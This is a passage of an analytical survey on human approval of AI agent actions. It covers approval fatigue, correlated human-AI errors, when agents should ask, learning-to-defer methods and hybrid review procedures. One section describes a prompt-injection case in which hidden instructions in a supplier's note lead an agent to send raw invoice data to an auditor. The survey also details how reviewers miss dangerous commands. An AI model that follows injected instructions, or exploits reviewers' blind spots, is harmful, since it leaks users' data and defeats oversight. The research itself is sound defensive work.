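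These two mistakes can lead a radiologist to revise an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, while the AI model puts it at 30%. Taken alone, the model's 30% is evidence for the finding, because it is higher than 10%. If the radiologist treats it as separate evidence, using the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, they will raise their estimate to about 50%. But their 40% already takes the shadow into account. If the model usually gives about 50% for an X-ray with such a shadow, its 30% is a reason to lower the estimate. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the model's prediction was between 20% and 60%, where correct reasoning would have lowered them.

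Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because radiologists took slightly longer when they saw the predictions, and paying some of them for accuracy didn't significantly change the effects. They gave the model's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were independent of their own, so they weren't simply adopting its answers. People who resist advice this much should keep more of their ability to catch errors than people who copy it, but they also gain less when the advice is right. The effect of AI varied widely among the radiologists, and 48% of them did better with it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

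### What an approval rate can show

In these experiments, the researchers knew which predictions were wrong. Developers of agents often know only how many proposals people accept. The share that people reject is

eA × catch rate + (1 − eA) × false-objection rate

where both rates are for a human who has seen the proposal. Claude Code's approval rate of 97% means 30 rejections in 1,000. These could come about in very different ways.

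| Bad proposals in 1,000 | Bad ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| 200 | 30 | 0 | 15% |

If the agent's error rate is known from another source, an approval rate limits the catch rate, which cannot exceed the share of proposals rejected divided by the error rate. If 10% of the proposals were bad, a 97% approval rate would mean that users caught at most 30% of the bad ones. If 3% or fewer were bad, the same approval rate would set no limit.

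A change in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. If that rate rose to 97%, users might have become less attentive, the agent might have improved, or it might be asking about safer commands.

Anthropic measured the catch rate directly by giving testers commands known to be dangerous, according to a summary by the software vendor Hyrax. Testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the adoption model, this would mean that they stopped examining about 70% of the prompts they would have examined at the start. Anthropic calls this decline approval fatigue. But fatigue can't explain most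 of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

These figures call for some caution because the account is second-hand, and Anthropic used the comparison with manual review to justify replacing most approval prompts with automatic checks. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who stopped sooner, or may have had different tasks.

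According to the same summary, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts. That is plausible, but a plan also contains more choices that a user may dislike. In some of those rejections, the user is probably clarifying what they wanted more than catching an error.

### How developers describe their own habits

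Developers' own accounts suggest that they often approve requests without reading them closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of survey respondents believed that they read permission requests carefully, and one participant said there was no way to go through them all.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

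Some of this could be justified trust, since developers were more careful about sensitive files. Other results are harder to explain that way. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The link with awareness remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

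Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote were about as likely as other developers to often approve some type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). An agent's designer therefore can't assume that a careful code reviewer will also catch a dangerous command. The developers chose to take part in the survey and described their own behaviour, so it is better evidence that these habits are common than of their exact rates.

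### Do reviewers become more lenient with experience?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked at what reviewers did rather than what they said. It followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents over seven months in 2025. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared body of code, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back for revision.

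Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share sent back for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. From the first tenth of people's reviews to the last, comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

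Yu and colleagues think that reviewers became used to approving and looked less closely, and they rule out some other explanations. The pull requests didn't get smaller. In the same repositories, approval of code written by humans fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. Approval was also more closely related to each reviewer's experience than to the date, which suggests that updates to the agents don't explain the whole rise in approval.

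Better code could still explain the higher approval rate. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, so they can't tell whether the code improved or reviewers caught fewer bad pull requests. Suppose that reviewers approve 80% of good pull requests and 10% of bad ones. If they stayed equally strict, approval would rise from 30.1% to 36.8% if the share of good pull requests went from about 29% to about 38%. If that share stayed at 29% and reviewers still approved 80% of the good ones, the same rise would mean that they now approved 19% of the bad ones, and their catch rate had fallen from 90% to 81%.

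The fall in comments is also ambiguous. It was largest among reviewers whose approval rates rose most, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of declining effort. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. Updates to the agents would show up as a trend over time, but the code can also improve as a reviewer gains experience, because people learn which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them.

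### When the prompt leaves out what matters

A careful reviewer will still miss an error if the approval request doesn't contain evidence of it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

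Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the command. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect.

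| Screen | Catch rate | False-objection rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact command | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| Linked events and their effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

With the short description, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests, even though they knew their task was to review. They had only 12 decisions to make, so fatigue from hundreds of earlier prompts can't have caused this. Most of the improvement came from adding information. It is uncertain whether reorganising it helped further, because after statistical adjustment the likely range for the change in unsafe approvals ran from a fall of 19.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.8.

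From the simplest screen to the most helpful one, the catch rate and the false-objection rate both rose by a factor of about 1.7, although better evidence might be expected to reduce false objections. The adoption model predicts this pattern when s falls, which would mean that people who saw more detail accepted fewer requests on trust. The detail may also have made them more suspicious in general. The evidence for either explanation is thin, because people rejected only 10 to 17 of the 120 legitimate requests on each screen.

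Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than in ordinary work. If one in 100 were unsafe and people behaved the same way, the most helpful screen would be better than the simplest only if a missed error were at least 19 times as bad as a false objection. Counting the extra 17 seconds per request would raise that threshold. A missed error could easily be that bad if it leaked invoices, but not if it only gave a file a bad name. People who rarely see an unsafe request may also look less closely than the volunteers did.

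Uninformative prompts also contribute to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. It identified the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched approval prompts off, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. Some reports fall into both groups.

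One of their examples is a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. If neither the agent nor the user has read the script, both lack the same evidence about its effects, and the user would probably have approved the command even without the agent's encouragement. In the adoption model, the problem is a low q0 rather than a high s, so a more attentive user would help only by opening the script.

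Users who switch prompts off save the effort of answering them but lose any chance of catching an error. Zhong and colleagues attribute this choice to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Their reports can't show how many errors those prompts would have stopped, since people rarely file a public report when a prompt keeps an agent from deleting something.

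## How should the decision to ask change when errors overlap?

An agent that can tell which of its actions are doubtful could ask only about those. How doubtful an action must be to justify a question depends on how likely the human is to notice the error, and therefore on how much the human's errors overlap with the agent's.

### A threshold for asking

Suppose an agent can estimate p, the probability that the action it is about to take is wrong. If it acts without asking, its expected loss is p·L. If it asks for approval, the question costs c. The human misses an error with probability 1 − q0, which costs L, and blocks a correct action with probability r1, which costs K. The expected loss from asking is therefore

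c + p(1 − q0)·L + (1 − p)·r1·K

This is less than p·L when

p > (c + r1·K)/(q0·L + r1·K)

An agent can also drop a doubtful action without asking anyone. That costs K if the action was correct and nothing if it was wrong. Asking is better than dropping the action when

p < ((1 − r1)·K − c)/((1 − q0)·L + (1 − r1)·K)

The table gives both limits for the earlier example, in which the agent and the human each err in 10% of cases, with L = 100, K = 10 and c = 1.

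| Phi | Catch rate, q0 | False-objection rate, r1 | Ask rather than act if p is above | Ask rather than drop the action if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.2% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 2.9% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 6.6% | 9.6% |

The lower limit hardly moves between a phi of 0 and 0.4, because missing an error is so harmful that a human who catches half of the agent's errors is still worth asking. The upper limit falls much faster. Suppose the agent thinks an action is 20% likely to be wrong and the human approves it. The action is then 2.7% likely to be wrong if their errors are independent, and 10.9% likely at a phi of 0.4. With these losses, the agent should drop any action more than 9.1% likely to be wrong, so at a phi of 0.4 approval wouldn't make this one safe enough to take. Above a phi of about 0.86, asking is never the best of the three options, whatever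 the value of p.

The best person to ask also depends on p. In the earlier comparison, someone who is right 75% of the time but errs independently was slightly more useful over all cases than someone who is right 90% of the time with a phi of 0.4. If the agent chooses case by case, it should ask the more accurate person when p is below about 8.3% and the more independent one when p is higher, because a higher p means more errors to catch and fewer correct actions to block.

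Higher stakes justify more questions only in proportion to the catch rate, because L enters the threshold only as q0·L. If two people raise equally many false objections, but one catches 90% of errors and the other 5%, the stakes must be 18 times as high to justify asking the second the same question. If q0 is zero, the threshold is above 1 and no stakes justify a question. For example, a user who can't read database code adds no protection by approving a script that rewrites the customer records. The agent would do better to reduce L by making a backup first.

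### The cases the agent would ask about

The table assumes that q0 and r1 are the same in every case. If some cases are hard for both the agent and the human, the human's catch rate will be lower in the cases the agent is unsure about, which are the ones it would ask about. The threshold then depends on the values of q0 and r1 for that kind of case.

Suppose a coding agent is 20% likely to have misread the dates in a supplier's file and 20% likely to have made a subtle mistake in some encryption code. The user knows the supplier and would catch 80% of the date errors, but only 2% of the encryption errors. With r1 at 0.06 for both, asking about the dates saves 14.5 on average, while asking about the encryption loses 1.1. If the two cases are equally common, the average catch rate is 41%, and an agent that used this average would ask about both.

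*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) criticises rules based only on the model's confidence because they ignore the person who will take over. This matters most when the agent can ask only a few questions. Before the costs of asking, the expected saving is 2 for a case with a p of 40% and a catch rate of 5%. It is 8 for a case with a p of 10% and a catch rate of 80%, even though the agent is much less doubtful about that case.

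### Why a shared blind spot is so hard to fix

The share of cases in which a query policy corrects an error is the product of three factors:

eA × P(agent asks, given that it is wrong) × P(human is right, given that the agent is wrong and asks)

A shared blind spot lowers the second and third factors together. The agent is confident, so it doesn't ask, and the human would have made the same mistake. Suppose 40 of an agent's 100 errors fall in this blind spot. The agent asks about 10% of them, and the human catches 10% of the ones the agent asks about. For the other 60 errors, both rates are 80%.

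| | Errors | Agent asks about | Human catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the blind spot | 60 | 48 | 38.4 |
| Inside the blind spot | 40 | 4 | 0.4 |

If the agent asked about all 36 remaining blind-spot errors, the human would catch only 3.6 of them. A designer might expect 27, because the human was right in 75% of the cases where the agent was wrong and asked. Replacing the human with someone who catches 80% of blind-spot errors, without changing when the agent asks, would be no better, raising the total number corrected from 0.4 to 3.2. Making both changes would correct 32.

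The second factor also depends on whether the agent's doubts predict its errors. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* tested this on simulated robot failures with six openly available vision-language models, which take images as well as text. When the failure was an object slipping from the gripper, Qwen2.5-VL always gave its confidence as 50 out of 100, and Cosmos-Reason2 always gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. Three of the six models asked for help on every failure, whether the penalty for asking was 1 or 10. The paper recommends basing the decision to ask on the model's measured accuracy for each type of failure instead of its stated confidence. The models were small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, so a leading model might judge its own accuracy better, but its designer would still have to check.

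### When a model fixes the human's reliability

The same paper's rule for when to ask assumes that the human's answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%, even on failures that the robot misdiagnoses. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11, including the second attempt, and a question costs 3. After an uninformative answer, the robot acts on its own diagnosis.

Suppose instead that the errors overlap, so that when the robot is wrong, the human is correct only 40% of the time and wrong 45% of the time. When the robot is right, the human's rates stay the same.

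| | Loss if the robot acts | Loss if it asks | Effect of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot right | 1 | 4.5 | Loses 3.5 |
| Robot wrong, fixed human reliability | 11 | 6 | Saves 5 |
| Robot wrong, overlapping errors | 11 | 10 | Saves 1 |

When errors overlap, the robot should ask only if its accuracy is below 1/(1 + 3.5), or about 22%, instead of the published 59%. A robot that is right 40% of the time should therefore stop asking, because asking now leads to a loss of 7.8, compared with 7.0 for acting.

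The human in this variation is also less accurate overall. For the robot with 40% accuracy, the human is right on 56% of failures instead of 80%. A human who was right 56% of the time independently of the robot would give the same expected loss of 7.8, as in the earlier result for equal losses, because a wrong repair causes the same loss whoever chose it. Overlap matters because it makes the human's accuracy vary with the robot's. The human is right on 72% of the failures the robot diagnoses with 80% accuracy, but on only 56% of those it diagnoses with 40% accuracy, which it is more inclined to ask about.

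The experiment can't show how large the overlap would be, because a script played the human. The script had access to the true cause and gave the correct answer 80% of the time, which mostly explains why four of the models reached a final accuracy of 70% to 81% when they asked. A real bystander might do worse on slipped objects, because someone watching the arm sees roughly what the camera sees. The best image classifier identified the cause of those failures only 55% of the time, while a classifier that used force measurements from the robot's wrist and gripper reached 99%. The paper doesn't establish whether people would do better than the image classifier.

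Reading its own force sensors may therefore help the robot more than asking a question. Qwen2.5-VL was right on 31% of these failures when it had only images, and on 51% when it also had the force data as text. The paper sets a penalty of 0.5 for consulting the sensors, which gives an expected loss of 6.4. If the human's reliability is fixed, asking has an expected loss of 5.5, so the robot should ask. With the overlapping errors assumed above, the expected loss from asking rises to 8.3, which is worse than reading the sensors (6.4) or acting at once (7.9).

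A correct answer also helps only if the agent can use it. The scripted answers normally named the cause in the same words as the model's list of options. When they instead described what a person might have noticed, such as the object sliding out of the fingers, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54%. The third factor should therefore measure how often the agent ends up with the right answer, which can be less often than the human knows it.

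Like *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), Wang and colleagues' model of limited attention assumes that the human's answers are always correct. In 864 simulated cases, their policy for sharing one human among several agents cost 18% to 31% less on average than common rules for when to ask. The savings may differ if the human can be wrong, because a question the human answers wrongly still delays the other agents' questions.

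The assumption also hides a form of overlap. In their model, an agent can search old records for a missing requirement before it asks, and each failed search makes another search less promising. After enough failures, the agent asks the human. But if a manager's only source for a part's required lead time is those same records, a failed search also suggests that the manager may not know it. Asking is a better response to failed searches when the human has another source, such as a conversation with the supplier.

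### Learning where the human is right

A designer can learn from examples instead of assuming a fixed reliability. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a system on inputs for which they have both the right answer and the expert's answer. The system has a classifier, which answers, and a rejector, which decides whether to hand the input to the expert. They prove that the best rule is to hand over an input when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on it.

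This rule doesn't include phi because it counts every error the same, and phi drops out when missed errors and false objections do equal harm. Overlap still affects the decision because the system learns the expert's accuracy separately for each kind of input. If the classifier is right on 55% of blurred photographs and the expert on 50%, the system leaves them to the classifier, even if the expert is far more accurate on photographs in general.

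Wei, Cao and Feng (2024), in *Exploiting Human-AI Dependence for Learning to Defer*, object that this form of the rule leaves out the dependence between model and expert. They restate the rule to make the dependence explicit, and report better results with a training method based on the new version. Dependence can't change which of the two is more likely to be right on a given input, so the improvement presumably comes from learning the rule better from limited data. If the losses are unequal, as with approval when L and K differ, the best rule itself depends on q0 and r1 for each kind of input. A system could estimate both from the same paired records.

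Training can also reduce the overlap. Mozannar and Sontag describe a case in which the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups and the classifier is too simple to handle both. Suppose the expert is always right on 600 of 1,000 inputs. The classifier can be right either on 70% of each group, or on 95% of the other 400 and half of the 600. The first version is more accurate alone, at 70% compared with 68%, but when the expert handles the 600, combined accuracy is 88% with the first version and 98% with the second. Mozannar and Sontag therefore train the classifier and rejector together, so that the classifier can specialize in the inputs the expert gets wrong.

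Hospitals often can't retrain the diagnostic AI they buy. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system developed largely at Google and DeepMind that leaves the AI unchanged and learns which of its confidence scores should lead to a handover to clinicians. Each training case must include the AI's score, the clinicians' conclusion and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test. From these, CoDoC estimates for every score whether the AI or the clinicians are more likely to be right, with an adjustable weight on missed disease compared with false alarms. The clinicians then read the handed-over cases without the AI's help.

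Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two readers examine each case and a third may settle disagreements. In one setting, CoDoC, handing some cases to this process, detected 68.3% of cancers and correctly cleared 96.9% of the other women, compared with 67.6% and 96.1% for the readers alone. It also needed 1.4 fewer human readings per case. Because the readings were historical, the result doesn't show how the clinicians would have performed if they had seen only the cases that CoDoC handed over.

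In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC reduced false alarms with three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues found that no rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement. Such a rule helps only if clinicians do better than the AI within some range of scores. If the AI gives a group of sick patients the same reassuring score as thousands of healthy ones, the rule can't separate them, even if clinicians would have recognised the disease. Separating them wouldn't help if the clinicians would also have missed the disease.

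Paired records also contain few of the errors that matter. The subset of UK mammograms used to fit CoDoC's rule had 243 cancers among 12,169 cases, and the AI and clinicians disagreed on only some of those cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues smoothed their estimates across neighbouring scores so that a handful of cases would not determine the rule. An agent with a few dozen known errors would have to group its cases much more coarsely.

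### When handing over cases changes the human

Learning from past answers works only if people judge the cases they receive the same way they judged the training examples. According to *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020), one of the two defining assumptions of learning to defer is that the human is fixed and does not learn. The human also answers without seeing the AI's prediction (*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, 2021), so they can't adopt it. But they still see an unusual selection of cases, which may affect their judgment.

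Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first examined which cases three deferral methods hand over to a human. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. With a target of handing over 10% of all cases, the methods handed over 38% to 48% of that class. When the researchers made one class of galaxy photographs rare in training, its share of the handed-over images rose from about half to about 90% with two methods, and from 46% to 67% with the third.

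They then tested how such a selection affects people. In the experiment, 226 online participants each labeled 150 galaxy images as "smooth" or "non-smooth". One of the methods had handed over these images. Participants were randomly assigned to see equal numbers of both types, 90% smooth or 90% non-smooth. They got no feedback and did not know the proportions. In the table's first and last rows, the accuracies on non-smooth images are calculated from the published averages.

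| Images shown | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half smooth | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | 65% | 66% |

People did worse on whichever kind of image they saw most. The groups' overall accuracies differ by about ten points, but the statistical test found no general effect of the proportions (p = 0.735). These findings are consistent because averaging each group's accuracies on the two kinds of image gives 72% to 75%. The unbalanced groups did badly overall because most of their images were the kind they had become worse at.

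Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mixture and began to doubt themselves after a run of identical answers, as students do in a multiple-choice test. In the unbalanced groups, participants who changed their answer after a longer run were less likely to be right. The overall answers are also consistent with this explanation. When 90% of the images were smooth, participants called about 57% of them smooth, compared with about 67% if they had judged each image as the balanced group did. However, the analysis of runs was exploratory, so the explanation needs a separate test.

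The effect could make a deferral system overestimate people's accuracy. Based on the balanced group's answers, the system would predict that people would be right on about 73% of a selection that is 90% smooth and 77% of one that is 90% non-smooth. They were right on only 65% and 66%. If the AI were right on 70% of either selection, handing that selection to people would look worthwhile but would lower accuracy. The effect can also increase the overlap between the AI's errors and people's, because the methods hand over mostly the class that the AI has had least training on, and people then make more mistakes on that class.

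Experts may not react the same way. Pesenti and colleagues note that earlier studies of visual searches, such as airport screening, found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, whereas the participants in their own experiment recognised the rare kind better. An agent that asks mostly about harmless actions could therefore make its user either worse or better at spotting a harmful one. A designer can't tell which from the user's answers to a balanced set of examples.

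People's accuracy also changes for reasons unrelated to the selection. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and hands over fewer cases when the expert's accuracy drops. It did better than a system that did not account for time, but the tests used simulated experts whose accuracy drifted along set curves.

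The same tracking could reveal a drop in accuracy caused by the handovers, if someone soon finds out which answers were right. The system observes the expert's accuracy only on the cases it hands over, so it would miss a drop on the others. If the agent and the human make the same mistake and nobody discovers it, the record may count the human's answer as correct, and the agent will keep asking the same person about the same kind of case.

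## How can the human's answer be kept independent?

People may repeat an agent's mistake because they saw its proposal, or because they have the same evidence, training or difficulty with the case. Hiding the proposal deals only with the first cause. To reduce the other shared mistakes, a designer can ask a different person, give the person evidence the agent lacked, or train the agent to make different mistakes.

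### Asking before showing the proposal

An agent that asks "May I delete these 40 customer records?" reveals its answer. It could instead show the records and ask which ones the company still needs. The user then has to judge for themselves, and the agent can compare the reply with its own plan. In the adoption model, asking this way sets s to zero.

The agent can also show its proposal after the user has answered and let the user reconsider. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide first. But people who have already decided may also ignore good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed ten datasets of human judgements made with and without AI advice. When the AI disagreed with people's own answer, they switched to its answer 34% of the time when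 it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. In four of the datasets, different people answered with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer these rates from differences between groups.

Suppose the person from the adoption example, who is right 75% of the time and errs independently of the agent, reconsiders at these rates. Their catch rate falls from 75% to 60%, and their false-objection rate falls from 25% to 16.5%. With L = 100, K = 10 and c = 1, asking is worth 4.25 if the agent uses their first answer and 3.52 if it uses the revised one. If K is 20, the two values are almost equal. So showing the person the proposal after they answer is useful mainly when false objections do a lot of harm.

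### Separate judgements and a tie-breaker

Berger and colleagues propose never showing people the AI's answer. In their procedure, the "hybrid confirmation tree", a human and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second human decides.

They compared this with ordinary AI advice, using more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. They simulated the procedure by taking the answers of people who had worked alone and trying every possible pair of first human and tie-breaker.

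The procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. It needed a tie-breaker in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of the studies also tested advice that came with an explanation. The procedure did better in 11 of these 16 comparisons, about the same in two and worse in three. All three losses came from the study of deceptive hotel reviews, in which people alone did little better than chance and so couldn't break ties reliably.

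The procedure gives the same result as a majority vote among two humans and the AI, but it consults the second human only when their vote could matter. If both humans have accuracy h, the AI has accuracy a and all errors are independent, the procedure's accuracy is

h² + 2h(1 − h)·a

The first term covers cases where both humans are right, and the second covers cases where only one is right and the AI agrees with that person. If each human is right 80% of the time, the procedure's accuracy is 0.64 + 0.32a. It beats both the AI alone and a majority vote of three such humans if the AI's accuracy is between 80% and about 94%.

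Correlated errors shrink this range. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found that the range disappears when humans and AI make nearly identical decisions. In six real datasets, the hybrid confirmation tree was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority of three humans and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

The procedure corrects an AI's mistake only if both humans disagree with the AI. If each human catches 54% of the AI's errors and they err independently, both will catch only 0.54², or about 29%, of those errors. The false-objection rate is also squared, so a rate of 10% falls to 1%. The procedure therefore protects the AI's correct answers well but leaves most of its errors uncorrected.

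Berger and colleagues' results show both effects. The procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in the 77% of cases where the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate where the AI was wrong. Tie-breakers chose the right answer in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right, but in only 47% when it was wrong. By comparison, people who got AI advice kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it.

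The tie-breakers never saw the AI's answer, so anchoring can't explain the 47%. A more likely explanation is that the cases the AI got wrong were also hard for people. Hiding the AI's answer from people can't remove this shared difficulty.

It also leaves some errors unchecked. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases, and the first human disagreed with it in 13% of all cases, so both were wrong in about 10%, and these errors passed without a tie-breaker. If the first human and the AI had erred independently, only about 7% would have passed this way.

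The procedure wins on average because the AI is right more than three times as often as it is wrong. Weighting the two differences by how often each situation occurs gives a gain of 0.77 × 10.4 − 0.23 × 11.9 = 5.3 points, close to the 4.45 from the pooled analysis. But this counts every error the same. If letting an AI error through does more harm than overruling a correct answer, the procedure beats advice only when

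L/K < (0.77 × 10.4)/(0.23 × 11.9) = 2.9

In the running example L is ten times K, so the procedure would do worse than advice, even before counting the tie-breaker's time. People who worked alone would do better than both. They were 17.2 points more accurate than the procedure where the AI was wrong and 15.9 points less accurate where it was right, so they do better when L/K is above about 3.1. An agent whose mistakes are very harmful should therefore stop as soon as the first human disagrees, rather than call a tie-breaker who may side with it.

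The limit also depends on which cases the agent asks about. If the two differences stayed the same but the AI were right in only 60% of cases, as it might be when an agent asks only about doubtful actions, the limit would fall from 2.9 to 1.3. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the limit would rise to about 17.

In medicine, missing a disease is often a more serious mistake than leaving an AI error uncorrected, and the procedure looks better when judged by missed disease. In all ten datasets, it correctly identified more of the positive cases, such as cancers, than AI advice did, but it did better on negative cases in only five. A designer can also set the AI to flag more cases as positive. Its answer will then differ more often from that of a doctor who misses a cancer, so more of those cases will go to a second doctor, along with more false alarms.

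These results come from recorded answers, not a live trial. Unlike real tie-breakers, the simulated ones didn't know that anyone had disagreed. Knowing this might lead people to take more care or to try to guess what the AI had said.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

An agent can share what it found without saying what it concluded. Jain and colleagues tested this on fact-checking by having people rate single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini as accurate or inaccurate. A separate AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often its verdicts agreed. Its confidence was 62% or less on 280 of the 1,918 sentences, and it was right on 60.5% of those.

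Ten groups of about 72 online raters saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows the results for three of these groups on the 280 sentences. The 45% is calculated from the published averages.

| What raters saw | Right where the AI was right | Right where the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
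| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Compared with raters who had no help, raters who saw only search results and quotes made fewer false objections and caught at least as many errors. Adding the reasoning and verdict reduced false objections further, but raters then missed more than half of the AI's errors. On these sentences, withholding the verdict would be better unless a false objection were nearly twice as bad as a missed error.

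Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may be sound even when the AI's verdict is wrong, so people can still draw the right conclusion from it. This works only if the AI selects its evidence well. Suppose an agent searches only an outdated manual and shows an engineer the relevant passage without giving a verdict. The engineer isn't anchored by the agent's conclusion, but has the same misleading evidence. Withholding the verdict can therefore reduce the errors they share through anchoring while increasing those they share through misleading evidence.

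Other ways of reducing the AI's influence were less effective. Showing raters two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, neither helped nor harmed them significantly. Offering a bonus for accuracy didn't stop the AI's verdict from misleading them. The lists of possible answers in Shi and colleagues' study didn't help much either. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another option was right, raters who picked one of the options chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% of the time when judging users' preferences.

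The benefit of evidence may not last. In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their accuracy without help on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%. Showing them evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered it to 70.0%. Designers who find that a form of help works for new users should therefore test it again once those users have experience.

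Practice may also have inflated the study's main result. The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of all sentences. Letting a majority of unassisted raters decide the 280 doubtful ones raised this to 89.3%, and giving raters the evidence raised it to 91.3%. But the round with evidence was open to people who had taken part before, so some of the second gain may come from practice. In the later round, the figures were 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. The gain may not carry over to other tasks, since combining human and AI judgements added only 0.4 points in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*.

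### Someone who knows something else

Hiding an agent's answer helps little if the person has the same information and training as the agent. Suppose an agent reads a factory's maintenance records and concludes that a pump is in good condition. A manager who reads the same records will probably agree. A technician who heard the pump grinding that morning has evidence the agent can't get from the records. *The hybrid confirmation tree* cites an argument by Choudhary and colleagues that combining human and AI judgements works best when the human has knowledge from experience, the AI has digital data, and both matter to the decision.

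There is little direct evidence for choosing people this way. Berger and colleagues varied the tie-breaker's skill instead of their background. In five studies, they sorted people into three groups by their accuracy without AI. With a tie-breaker from the best group, the procedure beat AI advice by 17 points when the first human was from the weakest group and by 5.6 points when the first human was also from the best. With a tie-breaker from the weakest group, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse than AI advice. Because only a minority of cases need a tie-breaker, an organisation could save its experts for this role. But the experts would never see cases in which a less skilled colleague makes the same mistake as the AI.

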